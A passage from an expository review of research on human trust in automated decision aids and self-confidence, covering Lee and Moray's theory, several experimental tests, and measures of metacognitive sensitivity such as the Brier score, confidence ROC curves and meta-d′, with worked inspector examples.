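Other results suggest that people's judgments of themselves and of the machine are partly linked. Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, first alone and then with a recommendation. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered trust slightly more when the first answer had been right, although the evidence for this was weaker. In the data that Gao and Lee used, one group's average self-confidence rose markedly when they took over from faulty automation. A single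 failure can thus leave a person with less trust and more self-confidence, so their preference changes more than either rating does.

Researchers still frame new studies around trust and self-confidence, as in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), although some later tests of the theory have not confirmed that the difference between the two predicts how people use automation.

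### Following the rule and still allocating badly

Lee and Moray's theory describes what people do. An operator who used it as advice would give each task to whichever she trusted more, herself or the automation, and she could do this perfectly and still allocate work badly.

Suppose the inspector now handles equal numbers of metal and plastic parts and must either judge each part herself or hand it to the aid without seeing the aid's answer. The aid correctly judges 98 percent of the plastic parts and 82 percent of the metal ones. She correctly judges 70 percent of the plastic parts and 90 percent of the metal ones. Overall, the aid is 90 percent accurate and she is 80 percent accurate, but she believes that she is right 85 percent of the time and the aid 75 percent. Because her self-confidence exceeds her trust, she follows the rule and judges every part herself. She gets 10 fewer parts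 in 100 right than if she had handed them all to the aid.

Her mistake may be hard to correct. If she learns about the aid's accuracy only by using it, she won't get the evidence that would raise her trust while she judges every part herself. She would need to try the aid on some parts even though she currently believes she shouldn't, and the rule gives her no reason to do that.

Now suppose someone shows her the correct overall figures. Her trust and self-confidence are then well calibrated, and under the rule she hands everything to the aid and gets 90 parts in 100 right. If she handed over only the plastic parts and kept the metal ones, she would get 94. The rule doesn't lead to this split because it compares one overall level of trust with one overall level of self-confidence.

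In Lee and See's terms, the inspector's trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the different functions of the automated system. An inspector with separate levels of trust and self-confidence for metal and for plastic could apply the rule to each material and reach 94. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Her trust would have poor resolution if it barely fell when a damaged camera cut the aid's accuracy on plastic parts from 98 to 60 percent, and she would keep handing over parts that she could judge better herself.

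The comparison also depends on how people use rating scales. An operator who rates both the automation and herself seven out of ten may not expect the same accuracy from each, so subtracting one rating from the other does not necessarily show whether she should use the automation. Accuracy is also not the only consideration. Letting the automation run a pump that she could control slightly better may still be worthwhile if it frees her to watch the heater.

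Even with separate and accurate ratings for each material, the inspector would keep her own judgment on every metal part, including the one in ten that she gets wrong. She could pick those out only if her case confidence were lower for them than for the rest.

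## Tests of the trust and self-confidence theory

The operators Lee and Moray studied chose whether to run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether the same theory explains how people use an aid they cannot turn off, which gives a recommendation on every case. If it does, people who trust the aid more should follow it more, and people with more self-confidence should follow it less.

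Eighty students at Tel Aviv University did the bar-sorting task. After some practice, each judged 60 pictures alone and rated their self-confidence from 1 to 5. They then practised for 80 trials with an aid, rated their trust in it on another five-point scale, and judged 200 more pictures with its help. The aid had a d′ of 2.6 for half of them and 1.05 for the other half. In each half, 20 people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and the other 20 learned this only during practice. Participants earned points for correct decisions and lost points for errors, and the points served as tickets in a cash lottery.

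Working alone, participants had an average d′ of 1.79, or about 81 percent correct, which put them between the two aids. They rated their trust in the better aid at 3.35 and in the weaker one at 2.53. Wiczorek and Meyer compared these ratings with an average self-confidence of 3.48, although the group averages they report (3.45 and 3.40) imply a slightly lower figure. Participants trusted the better aid about as much as themselves, even though it made roughly half as many errors, and trusted the weaker aid clearly less. Under Lee and Moray's theory, people with the better aid should have had no strong preference between using it and working alone, and people with the weaker one should have worked alone.

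Wiczorek and Meyer measured use of the aid by how far each person's cut-off moved from its position in the unaided block after a "Sort out" cue and after a "Pass" cue. The table also shows the best shift for a person with a d′ of 1.79. If the aid's errors are unrelated to how hard a picture is, the best shift equals the natural logarithm of the aid's odds of being right, divided by the person's d′.

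| Aid | Feedback | Shift after "Sort out" | Shift after "Pass" | Best shift | d′ with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (d′ 2.6) | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better (d′ 2.6) | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weaker (d′ 1.05) | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Weaker (d′ 1.05) | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, people gave the better aid a little over half the weight it should have had, and they did not do significantly better with it than alone. With feedback, their sensitivity came close to the aid's but did not exceed it. These results fit the theory reasonably well, but those for the weaker aid do not, because people used it even though they trusted it less than themselves, and their d′ fell significantly below their unaided level.

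Wiczorek and Meyer seem too strict in calling any use of the weaker aid a mistake on the ground that it could not raise participants' sensitivity. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time still carries some information, and a person who shifted her cut-off by 0.5 in response to it should have reached a d′ of just under 2.0. Participants who received feedback shifted by about that much and still lost accuracy, so the average weight they gave the aid can't explain the loss. They may have examined the bars less carefully once they expected a cue, or moved their cut-offs inconsistently. They may also have tired, since the long aided block always came last.

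The correlations also went partly against the theory. People who trusted their aid more after practice shifted their cut-offs more after "Pass" cues (r = 0.31), but not after "Sort out" cues. Self-confidence in the unaided block predicted neither shift. But the 0.31 correlation covers all 80 people, who were using two different aids. People trusted and used the better aid more, which would produce some correlation even if trust made no difference among people with the same aid. Wiczorek and Meyer also correlated behaviour with trust and self-confidence separately, whereas the theory is about the difference between them.

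The effect of feedback is harder to reconcile with the theory. Feedback made people follow the better aid more, yet their trust in it was almost the same with feedback as without (3.4 and 3.3). Their self-confidence after the aided block was higher with feedback (4.0 against 3.2), which, according to the theory, should have made them follow the aid less. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge, though, that this self-confidence rating concerned decisions made with the aid, so participants may have been rating the combined performance.

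### Contributing as a member of a team

Wiczorek and Meyer expected overconfidence to explain why people underuse good aids, but came to doubt that it was the main reason. They propose instead that people misjudge how to divide the work. People who are told that a system is there to assist them may feel they should use it even if it is poor. If they also see the task as their own, they may feel they should contribute even if the aid is better than they are. They would then rely partly on themselves and partly on the aid whatever its quality, giving too little weight to a good aid and too much to a bad one.

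The idea draws on research about advice between people. Wiczorek and Meyer discuss a study in which experts accepted about 20 percent of novices' advice, presumably because the novices meant well, and even novices accepted no more than 40 percent of the advice they received. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people of unequal ability did worse together than the better one did alone.

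Wiczorek and Meyer arrived at this explanation after seeing their results, and they did not ask participants whether they felt obliged to use the aid or to contribute. A wish to take part also can't fully explain the results, since people gave more weight to the better aid and followed it more closely when they had feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest testing the explanation by varying how much responsibility the person has, for instance by letting the system carry out its decisions unless someone intervenes. If people override aids to do their share, they should override them less often when the system is responsible for the task, even if their trust and self-confidence stay the same.

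### Aids that people can switch on

Wiczorek and Meyer's correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance is higher than most. Patton collected 25 such correlations from earlier research, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. She puts the average at 0.15, although other passages of her dissertation give 0.13 and 0.11. By any of these figures, trust accounts for about 2 percent or less of the variance in automation use. The three correlations she took from Lee and Moray's 1992 study of the pasteurization plant were all negative, around −0.2. With only 18 operators, they could easily have arisen by chance, but they give no evidence that operators who trusted the automation more used it more.

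Patton suspected that the decision to switch an aid on might depend on different things from the decision to follow one that is always present. In her first experiment, about 150 undergraduates matched package barcodes in a simulated warehouse while watching a truck fill up. They had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An aid could flash "DISPATCH" over the truck, but it erred on 2 trials in 15. Participants tried the task with and without the aid, then chose whether to have it for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

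People who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not distinguish those who chose it once from those who chose it twice. Self-confidence distinguished all three groups, with more confident people choosing the aid less often. The gap between trust and self-confidence also distinguished all three, and Patton concludes that this gap is one of the main influences on the choice.

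She collected the ratings after each choice block so that the questions would not prompt people to think about trust when choosing. The choice may therefore have affected the ratings. Someone who had just dispatched trucks without help might well have felt more capable of doing so afterward.

The ratings also don't fit the exact form of Lee and Moray's rule. On ten-point scales, participants rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust, yet more than half chose the aid each time. Either many participants broke the rule or a 6 for self-confidence did not mean the same as a 6 for trust.

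In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of 5 to 20 other ships was following them. An aid that coloured suspected followers raised accuracy from 26 to 43 percent. In the last eight trials, participants could choose whether to switch it on. The difference between trust and self-confidence correlated with use at 0.27, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), although Patton counts it as support for the theory. A few participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid. Unaided accuracy was almost uncorrelated with use (r = 0.007), so people who did poorly without the aid were no more likely to switch it on.

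The third experiment used 2, 15 or 28 ships, and the 86 participants in the analysis rated their trust and self-confidence after each block in which they could choose the aid. Across all these blocks, trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.32, accounting for about 10 percent of the variance. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly, at −0.28, while trust alone correlated at only 0.12. With 2 ships, the difference between the ratings had no reliable relation to use.

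The most informative comparison in this experiment is between easy and hard blocks done by the same people. When participants moved from 2 ships to 15, their average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, while their trust stayed at 3.2. Across the experiment, use of the aid was 45 percent with 2 ships and 78 percent with 15. The theory predicts this increase when the task gets harder and the aid seems no different. But Patton also found that the number of ships predicted use even after controlling for self-confidence, so the self-confidence rating did not capture everything that made people want help.

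### Aids whose reliability changes

If trust drives reliance, a change in the aid's accuracy should change trust first and then behaviour. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested the first step in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with an aid whose accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another. Trust declined in both groups. It increased only in a second experiment, in which the aid's accuracy started at 70 percent. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after experience with a very unreliable system.

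Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's accuracy influenced trust more when people's self-confidence was higher. This suggests that self-confidence does more than compete with trust and may help people adjust their trust to the aid's actual accuracy. The researchers did not establish why, but one possible reason is that participants had no feedback, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. Suppose a person is right on 70 percent of images, her errors are unrelated to the aid's, and she treats every disagreement as the aid's mistake. An aid that is right half the time will agree with her on 50 percent of images, and a perfect aid on 70 percent. She would notice that the second aid was better, whereas someone with no faith in her own answers would learn nothing from agreement. However, the confident person would still believe that the perfect aid was wrong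 30 percent of the time.

Holland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 participants and measured reliance directly, as the share of disagreements with the aid in which people gave up their first answer. Average trust and self-confidence barely changed in either group, yet people switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The change was small, about two or three percentage points for each ten-point change in the aid's accuracy. The difference between the two groups' trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own.

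Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can change without trust. They also infer that participants could not assess their own performance and followed the aid whether or not their first answers were right. The data also allow an almost opposite reading. As an aid improves, it disagrees less often with correct answers, so a person who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose she is right 70 percent of the time and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She is then wrong in 30 percent of disagreements with an aid that is 50 percent accurate, and in 79 percent with one that is 90 percent accurate. If she tends to feel less sure when she is wrong, she will defer to the aid more often as it improves, even if her opinion of it stays the same. Separating these explanations would require a confidence rating for each answer, which the researchers did not collect.

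In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli then told 80 new participants the correct answer after every trial. The group that started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even though the aid ended up no better than guessing. Trust did not follow the later changes in the aid's accuracy in either group, and self-confidence again stayed flat. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, so they relied on it to some extent. This doesn't show that they adjusted their reliance, because someone who defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements will also do better with a better aid.

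### Why the results differ

The studies measured different decisions, which Patton thinks probably accounts for much of the conflict between her results and Wiczorek and Meyer's. Once a recommendation is on the screen, a person can give it some weight even if she thinks she is the better judge, and often she should. A switch forces her to choose between having the aid on or off, which is closer to what Lee and Moray's operators did. However, Patton's participants still made the final decision after switching the aid on. Her results are therefore about who asks for a recommendation, not whether the same attitudes predict who overrides it.

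In Lee and Moray's model, use of an aid on each trial depends on trust and self-confidence at that time. Wiczorek and Meyer, however, used self-confidence ratings from before participants had met the aid to predict their behaviour over 200 later trials, during which their opinions could have changed. Frequent ratings avoid this problem, but a person who answers the same two questions 30 times may start to repeat earlier answers, which would make trust and self-confidence look more stable than they are.

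A correlation between people can also hide a relationship that holds within each of them. Suppose one operator's trust rises from 4 to 6 out of ten and her use of automation rises from 50 to 70 percent. Another operator tends to give higher ratings but prefers manual control. His trust rises from 7 to 9 and his use from 30 to 50 percent. Both use the automation more when they trust it more, but the one with the higher ratings uses it less. Lee and Moray's model allows for this with a separate bias for each operator. Wiczorek and Meyer's correlations do not, and neither do most of those in Patton's review. The overall correlations in Patton's third experiment combine several blocks from each participant, so they mix differences between participants with changes within each participant.

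Subtracting one rating from another also combines the measurement error of both. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people how much they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task, and that they were better than the automation. The combined answer correlated with use at 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the subtraction, so asking for a direct comparison did not improve the prediction.

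Another approach is to measure trust and self-confidence with the same questions. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) adapted a questionnaire about trust in automation to measure people's confidence in their own ability to find mines in sonar images. Matched questions make the two scores easier to compare, but equal scores may still not imply equal accuracy. Researchers could instead ask how many of the next 100 cases the person and the aid would each get right. Both answers would then be on the same scale, and researchers could compare each with the actual number correct.

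## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

A single rating of self-confidence cannot show whether a person is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau make this criticism of the self-ratings common in clinical and social psychology, such as asking people to rate their memory from 1 to 10. If someone's rating differs greatly from their test score, they may be reluctant to give themselves a low mark, or they may not notice their mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a confidence rating for each answer and a record of whether that answer was right.

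### Four inspectors with the same accuracy

Each of the four invented inspectors below judges 100 parts and gets 70 right. After each part, they state the chance that their answer is correct.

| Inspector | Less confident answers | More confident answers | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% sure: 30 of 50 right | 80% sure: 40 of 50 right | 0 |
| Ben | 80% sure: 30 of 50 right | 100% sure: 40 of 50 right | +20 points |
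| Carla | 70% sure every time: 70 of 100 right | none | 0 |
| Dan | 60% sure: 35 of 50 right | 80% sure: 35 of 50 right | 0 |

The last column measures metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency toward high or low confidence. Ben is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the others show no bias. Subtracting accuracy from confidence works only if people state their confidence as a probability, since a rating of 4 out of 6 doesn't correspond to a particular accuracy. Even percentages can mislead in a task with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time. Someone who writes "0 percent" for a guess probably means that she has no idea, not that she is certain to be wrong. She will look underconfident unless the scale starts at 50.

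Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy at each level of confidence. A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence. Ana's two points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and Ben's lie 20 points below it. Dan's curve is flat because he is right 70 percent of the time whether he says 60 or 80. He is underconfident at 60 and overconfident at 80, and the two errors cancel out in his average. According to Fleming and Lau, most people's curves resemble Ben's more than Ana's, with stated confidence above accuracy.

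Ana and Ben have equal metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Each gave the higher rating to 40 of their 70 right answers (57 percent) and to 10 of their 30 wrong ones (33 percent). Dan gave his higher rating to half of his right answers and half of his wrong ones, and Carla gave every answer the same rating, so neither has any metacognitive sensitivity. Ben's ratings are all too high, but he can still use them to help decide which answers to defend, which Carla cannot do with her perfectly calibrated ratings.

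### The Brier score

Researchers who study probability judgments often combine these properties in the Brier score, which is the average of (f − c)² over all answers. Here f is the stated probability of being right, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

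outcome variance = c̄ × (1 − c̄)

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ(fⱼ − c̄ⱼ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ(c̄ⱼ − c̄)²

N is the number of answers, and c̄ is the share that are right. Nⱼ is the number of answers given with stated confidence fⱼ, and c̄ⱼ is the share of those that are right. Σ sums over the confidence levels. Resolution is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, so it is a form of metacognitive sensitivity.

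All four inspectors have an outcome variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Ben's two ratings are each 0.2 too high, which gives a calibration error of 0.04. His accuracy at each level differs by 0.1 from his overall accuracy, which gives a resolution of 0.01.

| Inspector | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
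| Dan | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |

Ben ranks last, behind two people whose confidence doesn't indicate which of their answers are right. The score is a reasonable measure of how far to believe someone's stated percentages, but a poor measure of whether they can choose when to override an aid.

In an example from Fleming and Lau, a person gets 60 percent of general knowledge questions right, and states 90 percent confidence in every right answer and 80 percent in every wrong one. Her confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50 percent" every time. Her resolution is already at its maximum by Fleming and Lau's formula, although they say it could be higher if she spread her ratings more widely. The formula depends on how accurate she is at each level of confidence, not on how far apart the levels are.

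### The confidence ROC curve

A more direct measure of sensitivity treats each confidence rating as a detection task in which the inspector tries to pick out her own right answers. High confidence in a right answer is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong answer is a type 2 false alarm. If the scale has several levels, each can serve as the cut-off for "high", giving its own hit rate and false alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates produces the type 2 receiver operating characteristic, or confidence ROC curve.

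Suppose an inspector judges 100 parts, gets 80 right, and rates her confidence from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers rated at least this high | Share of wrong answers rated at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts at zero and passes through the four points in the last two columns. The area under it divides into four vertical strips, whose widths are the steps between false alarm rates (0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35) and whose average heights are 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. Multiplying each width by its average height and adding the results gives an area of 0.70. An area of 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect responses at all, and an area of 1 would mean that it separates them perfectly.

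The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer of hers has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. There are 80 × 20, or 1,600, pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 944 of them and the lower in 304, and the ratings are equal in 352. Adding half of the 352 to the 944 and dividing by 1,600 gives 0.70 again.

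The gamma correlation, long popular in memory research, uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties:

gamma = (944 − 304) / (944 + 304) = 0.51

Because gamma leaves out ties, it depends on how people use the scale. Suppose the inspector could say only "sure" or "unsure". Her gamma would be 0.58 if she were cautious and said "sure" only where she had given a 4, and 0.66 if she were bolder and said it for a 2, 3 or 4. The area would be 0.625 in both cases. Fleming and Lau warn that a difference in gamma between two groups may therefore reflect only a difference in bias. They raise the same objection to phi, the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. In the extreme case, a shy person who rates every answer "unsure" shows no correlation, even if she could have told her right answers from her wrong ones.

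### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

An inspector who guesses about every part cannot know which guesses are right, because they are right only by chance. In general, the less she can see, the less she can know about her own mistakes. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a measure that accounts for this limit.

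Maniscalco and Lau's method starts from an ideal observer, who bases confidence on the same perceived evidence as the decision. If the inspector were ideal, she would be more confident the further a part's perceived length lay from her cut-off between "pass" and "reject". Her d′ and that cut-off would determine the shape of her confidence ROC curve. Maniscalco and Lau take a person's actual curve and calculate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce it. They call this value meta-d′.

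With one level of "high" confidence and no leaning toward either answer, the calculation is short. If m is meta-d′ and k is how far from the cut-off a part must lie before the inspector reports high confidence:

share of right answers rated high = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

share of wrong answers rated high = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The inspector in the last example is right 80 percent of the time, so her d′ is 1.68 if she is equally accurate with faulty and intact parts. She gave high confidence ratings (3 or 4) to 70 percent of her right answers and 40 percent of her wrong ones. An ideal inspector with the same d′ who was confident in 70 percent of right answers would be confident in 31 percent of wrong ones. Her actual percentages give m = 1.34 and k = 0.61. Her confidence is therefore about as informative as that of an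 ideal inspector who gets 75 percent of parts right.

Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, and is about 0.8 here. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30 percent of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person rates their confidence.

In practice, software fits all levels of confidence at once. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, explains that researchers usually count how often each level of confidence occurred for each combination of stimulus and response, and the software finds the meta-d′ and confidence cut-offs that make those counts most probable. He gives an example using simulated data in which d′ is 2. When he adds random noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings, but not to the evidence behind the decisions, accuracy stays the same and meta-d′/d′ falls to about 0.64.

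The ratio can also exceed 1 if a person learns something between deciding and rating their confidence, as when an inspector presses the wrong button and notices at once. But Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against automatically reading ratios below 1 as lost information or ratios above 1 as extra information. The ratio also falls when a person's standard for "high" confidence drifts from case to case, and it rises when easy and hard cases are combined.

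High metacognitive efficiency does not guarantee high sensitivity. An inspector with poor eyesight and an efficiency of 1 uses everything she sees when she rates her confidence, but she may see too little to know when the aid is wrong. A sharp-eyed colleague with an efficiency of 0.7 may know it more often. Researchers need efficiency to compare people's self-monitoring across tasks of different difficulty, but a person deciding whether to override an aid needs sensitivity, whether it comes from better perception or better self-monitoring.

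### Dependence on performance and on average confidence

The confidence ROC area rises with accuracy even for an ideal observer. If all cases are equally hard and the observer favors neither answer, the area is about 0.67 at 70 percent accuracy, 0.76 at 80 percent and 0.86 at 90 percent. An expert with an area of 0.80 and a novice with one of 0.67 may therefore be monitoring themselves equally well. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points to a related risk. People who perform well on two tasks may score high on metacognitive sensitivity in both, and the correlation can then look like a general talent for self-knowledge.

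The same problem affects Kruger and Dunning's finding that the worst performers overrate themselves most. Fleming and Lau point out that poor performers should be worse at judging their own answers simply because they have less information. Kruger and Dunning prefer the explanation that the skills needed to do a task are also needed to judge how well one has done it. If so, poor performers would also have lower metacognitive efficiency. Kruger and Dunning's single self-ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

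Rahnev compared 17 measures using six large datasets from perceptual tasks with two possible answers. He compared easy and hard conditions to test the effect of performance. He tested the effect of metacognitive bias by recoding the same ratings so that they leaned toward the high or the low end of the scale. The table gives his average effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. An ideal measure of metacognitive ability would have zeros in both columns.

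| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ROC area | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |

Dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of performance, while subtracting d′ overcorrects. Average confidence has smaller effects, but they contradict the common description of the ROC area as free of bias. Fleming and Lau call this area theoretically uninfluenced by a person's overall tendency to report high confidence, but in Rahnev's data it rose when average confidence was higher.

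Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, reached similar conclusions from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments that then included 6,912 people. For most analyses he kept the 1,757 who had at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance. For each one-point rise in d′, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by 0.08 and the difference between them fell by 0.17. An increase in accuracy from 70 to 90 percent would therefore lower the ratio by about 0.12, compared with a typical value of 0.8. The difference depends more on d′ because someone who rates confidence at random has a meta-d′ of zero at any level of accuracy, so subtracting d′ gives her a lower score the better she performs.

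Guggenmos allows that part of this relationship may be real. People who put more effort into a task may have less left for monitoring themselves, or people with high ability may be good at both. Researchers could try to avoid the question by adjusting the difficulty until everyone is equally accurate, but doing this during the experiment gives each person a mixture of easier and harder cases. That inflates the scores, because it is easy to be more confident about easy cases than hard ones.

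### The number of cases needed

Measures of metacognition are noisy. Rahnev tested how sensitive they are to corrupted data by lowering confidence by one point on some right answers and raising it by one point on some wrong ones. In one dataset, corrupting 2 percent of the ratings lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and corrupting 6 percent lowered it to 0.72. The effect of corrupting 2 percent was about a third of the ordinary fluctuation between batches of 50 trials, and about equal to the fluctuation between batches of 400.

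He also tested whether the measures rank people consistently. Split-half reliability compares scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, and test–retest reliability compares scores from different days. A value of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Trials per score | Split-half reliability, average of 17 measures | Test–retest reliability of meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
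| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The test–retest figures come from one dataset of 70 people tested on six days. The unadjusted measures were more reliable than the adjusted ones. The simplest unadjusted measure, average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones, reached 0.75 with 400 trials. Rahnev suspects the unadjusted measures did better partly because they depend on d′, which is itself fairly stable from day to day.

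The split-half reliability of 0.86 at 100 trials looks too high. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the reliability of 0.42 at 50 trials should rise to only about 0.60 when the number of trials doubles. Across the Confidence Database, Guggenmos found lower split-half reliabilities for the ratio (he calls them test–retest reliabilities), at 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 trials and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. Rahnev attributes the difference to many of those experiments mixing conditions. Both recommend at least 400 trials for comparing individuals, although Rahnev considers 100 enough for comparing conditions within the same people.

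Reliability also depends on how often people are right. In simulations by Guggenmos, 400 to 600 trials gave a reliability of about 0.8 when accuracy was 80 percent, but only 0.4 when it was 60 percent. Reliability also varied with the format of the question, averaging 0.83 in experiments where people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, compared with 0.51 where they rated their confidence afterward.

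Too few trials can also create false findings about groups. Fleming simulated groups of 20 people and found that the usual fitting methods too often gave an efficiency different from the true one when each person had fewer than about 200 trials. His alternative method fits the whole group together, using the group's overall pattern to stabilize each person's estimate. It kept false findings under control with as few as about 50 trials per person.

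General confidence is much easier to measure than metacognitive efficiency. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports data from 120 volunteers who played a 40-trial perceptual game 15 times over eight weeks. Their average confidence had a reliability of 0.86 across sessions, about twice what Rahnev found for metacognitive efficiency with ten times as many trials. A study that relates both measures to people's use of an aid will therefore detect an effect of general confidence more easily than an equally strong effect of efficiency.

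### Confidence in disagreement cases

These measures usually pool every case a person judges, but a person can override the aid only when the two disagree. Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones overall may not do so in those disagreements.

Suppose an inspector and an aid judge 1,000 parts. On 500 easy parts, both are always right and her confidence is always high. On 500 hard parts, she is right 50 percent of the time and the aid 60 percent, and her confidence is always low. She gives 750 right answers, 500 of them with high confidence, and 250 wrong answers, all with low confidence. Her type 2 hit rate is 67 percent and her false alarm rate is zero, which gives an ROC area of 0.83. If "high" means 100 percent sure and "low" means 50 percent sure, she is also perfectly calibrated.

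She and the aid disagree only about hard parts. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 250 of them, and she is right about 100 of those and the aid about 150. Her confidence is low in all 250, so the area within disagreement cases is 0.5. She knows which parts are hard, but that does not help her decide when to override, because the same parts are hard for the aid. She is also poorly calibrated in these cases, since she claims a 50 percent chance of being right in each disagreement but is right in only 40 percent of them.

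A second inspector has the same accuracy and the same aid. Her confidence is high for an arbitrary half of the easy parts. On the hard parts, it is high for 80 percent of her right answers and 20 percent of her wrong ones, whatever the aid recommends.

| | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area, all cases | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| ROC area, disagreement cases | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct decisions if she always follows the aid | 800 | 800 |
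| Correct decisions if she overrides only with high confidence | 800 | 850 |

The second inspector looks worse by the usual measure, but only her overrides would help. If she overrides the aid only when her confidence is high, she makes 80 beneficial overrides and 30 harmful ones. The first inspector would make no overrides under that rule. If she instead overrode the aid at every disagreement, she would get 750 parts right.

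Suppose an inspector overrides the aid only when her confidence exceeds a cut-off. Among cases where she and the aid disagree, her type 2 hit rate is then the share of possible beneficial overrides that she makes, and her type 2 false alarm rate is the share of possible harmful ones. The ROC curve for these cases shows every combination of the two rates that she could reach by moving her cut-off. For overriding to help, the hit rate must exceed the false alarm rate by a factor that grows with the aid's accuracy, so an area under the curve above 0.5 is not enough.

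Suppose the earlier curve, with an area of 0.70, describes an inspector's confidence when she disagrees with the aid. At her strictest cut-off, she would make 40 percent of the possible beneficial overrides and 15 percent of the possible harmful ones, a ratio of 2.7. In the earlier example of a thousand parts, that ratio would exceed the 1.71 needed with the 80 percent aid, but none of her cut-offs would reach the 8.1 needed with the 95 percent aid.

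To estimate this curve, researchers must record each person's first answer and confidence rating before the recommendation appears. They also need many cases. In the example with the 80 percent aid, people disagreed with the aid in 38 percent of cases. At that rate, the 200 aided decisions that each of Wiczorek and Meyer's participants made would include about 76 disagreements, and collecting 400 disagreements would require more than 1,000 decisions per person.

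## Overconfidence and poor discrimination as separate causes of harmful overrides

People who make many harmful overrides may be overconfident in general, or they may be hardly any more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The two problems can cause about the same number of wrong decisions, but becoming more cautious helps much more with the first. The earlier example of 1,000 parts shows why. An inspector who is right 70 percent of the time and an aid that is right 80 percent of the time disagree on 380 of those parts. The inspector is right on 140 of them and the aid on 240.

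### Two inspectors who score below the aid

Suppose two inspectors, Eva and Frank, judge these parts with this aid. Each overrides the aid when their confidence about a disputed part exceeds a personal cut-off. Each inspector's confidence follows a bell curve for the parts they judged correctly, and an equally wide bell curve with a lower centre for the parts they misjudged. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the inspector's confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect judgments.

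Eva overrides the aid on 91 percent of the disputed parts where she is right and on 60 percent of those where she is wrong. Frank's figures are 60 and 45 percent. The distances follow from the same formula as d′:

Eva: z(0.91) − z(0.60) = 1.34 − 0.25 = 1.09

Frank: z(0.60) − z(0.45) = 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38

Both would do better by never overriding the aid, which would give them 800 correct decisions:

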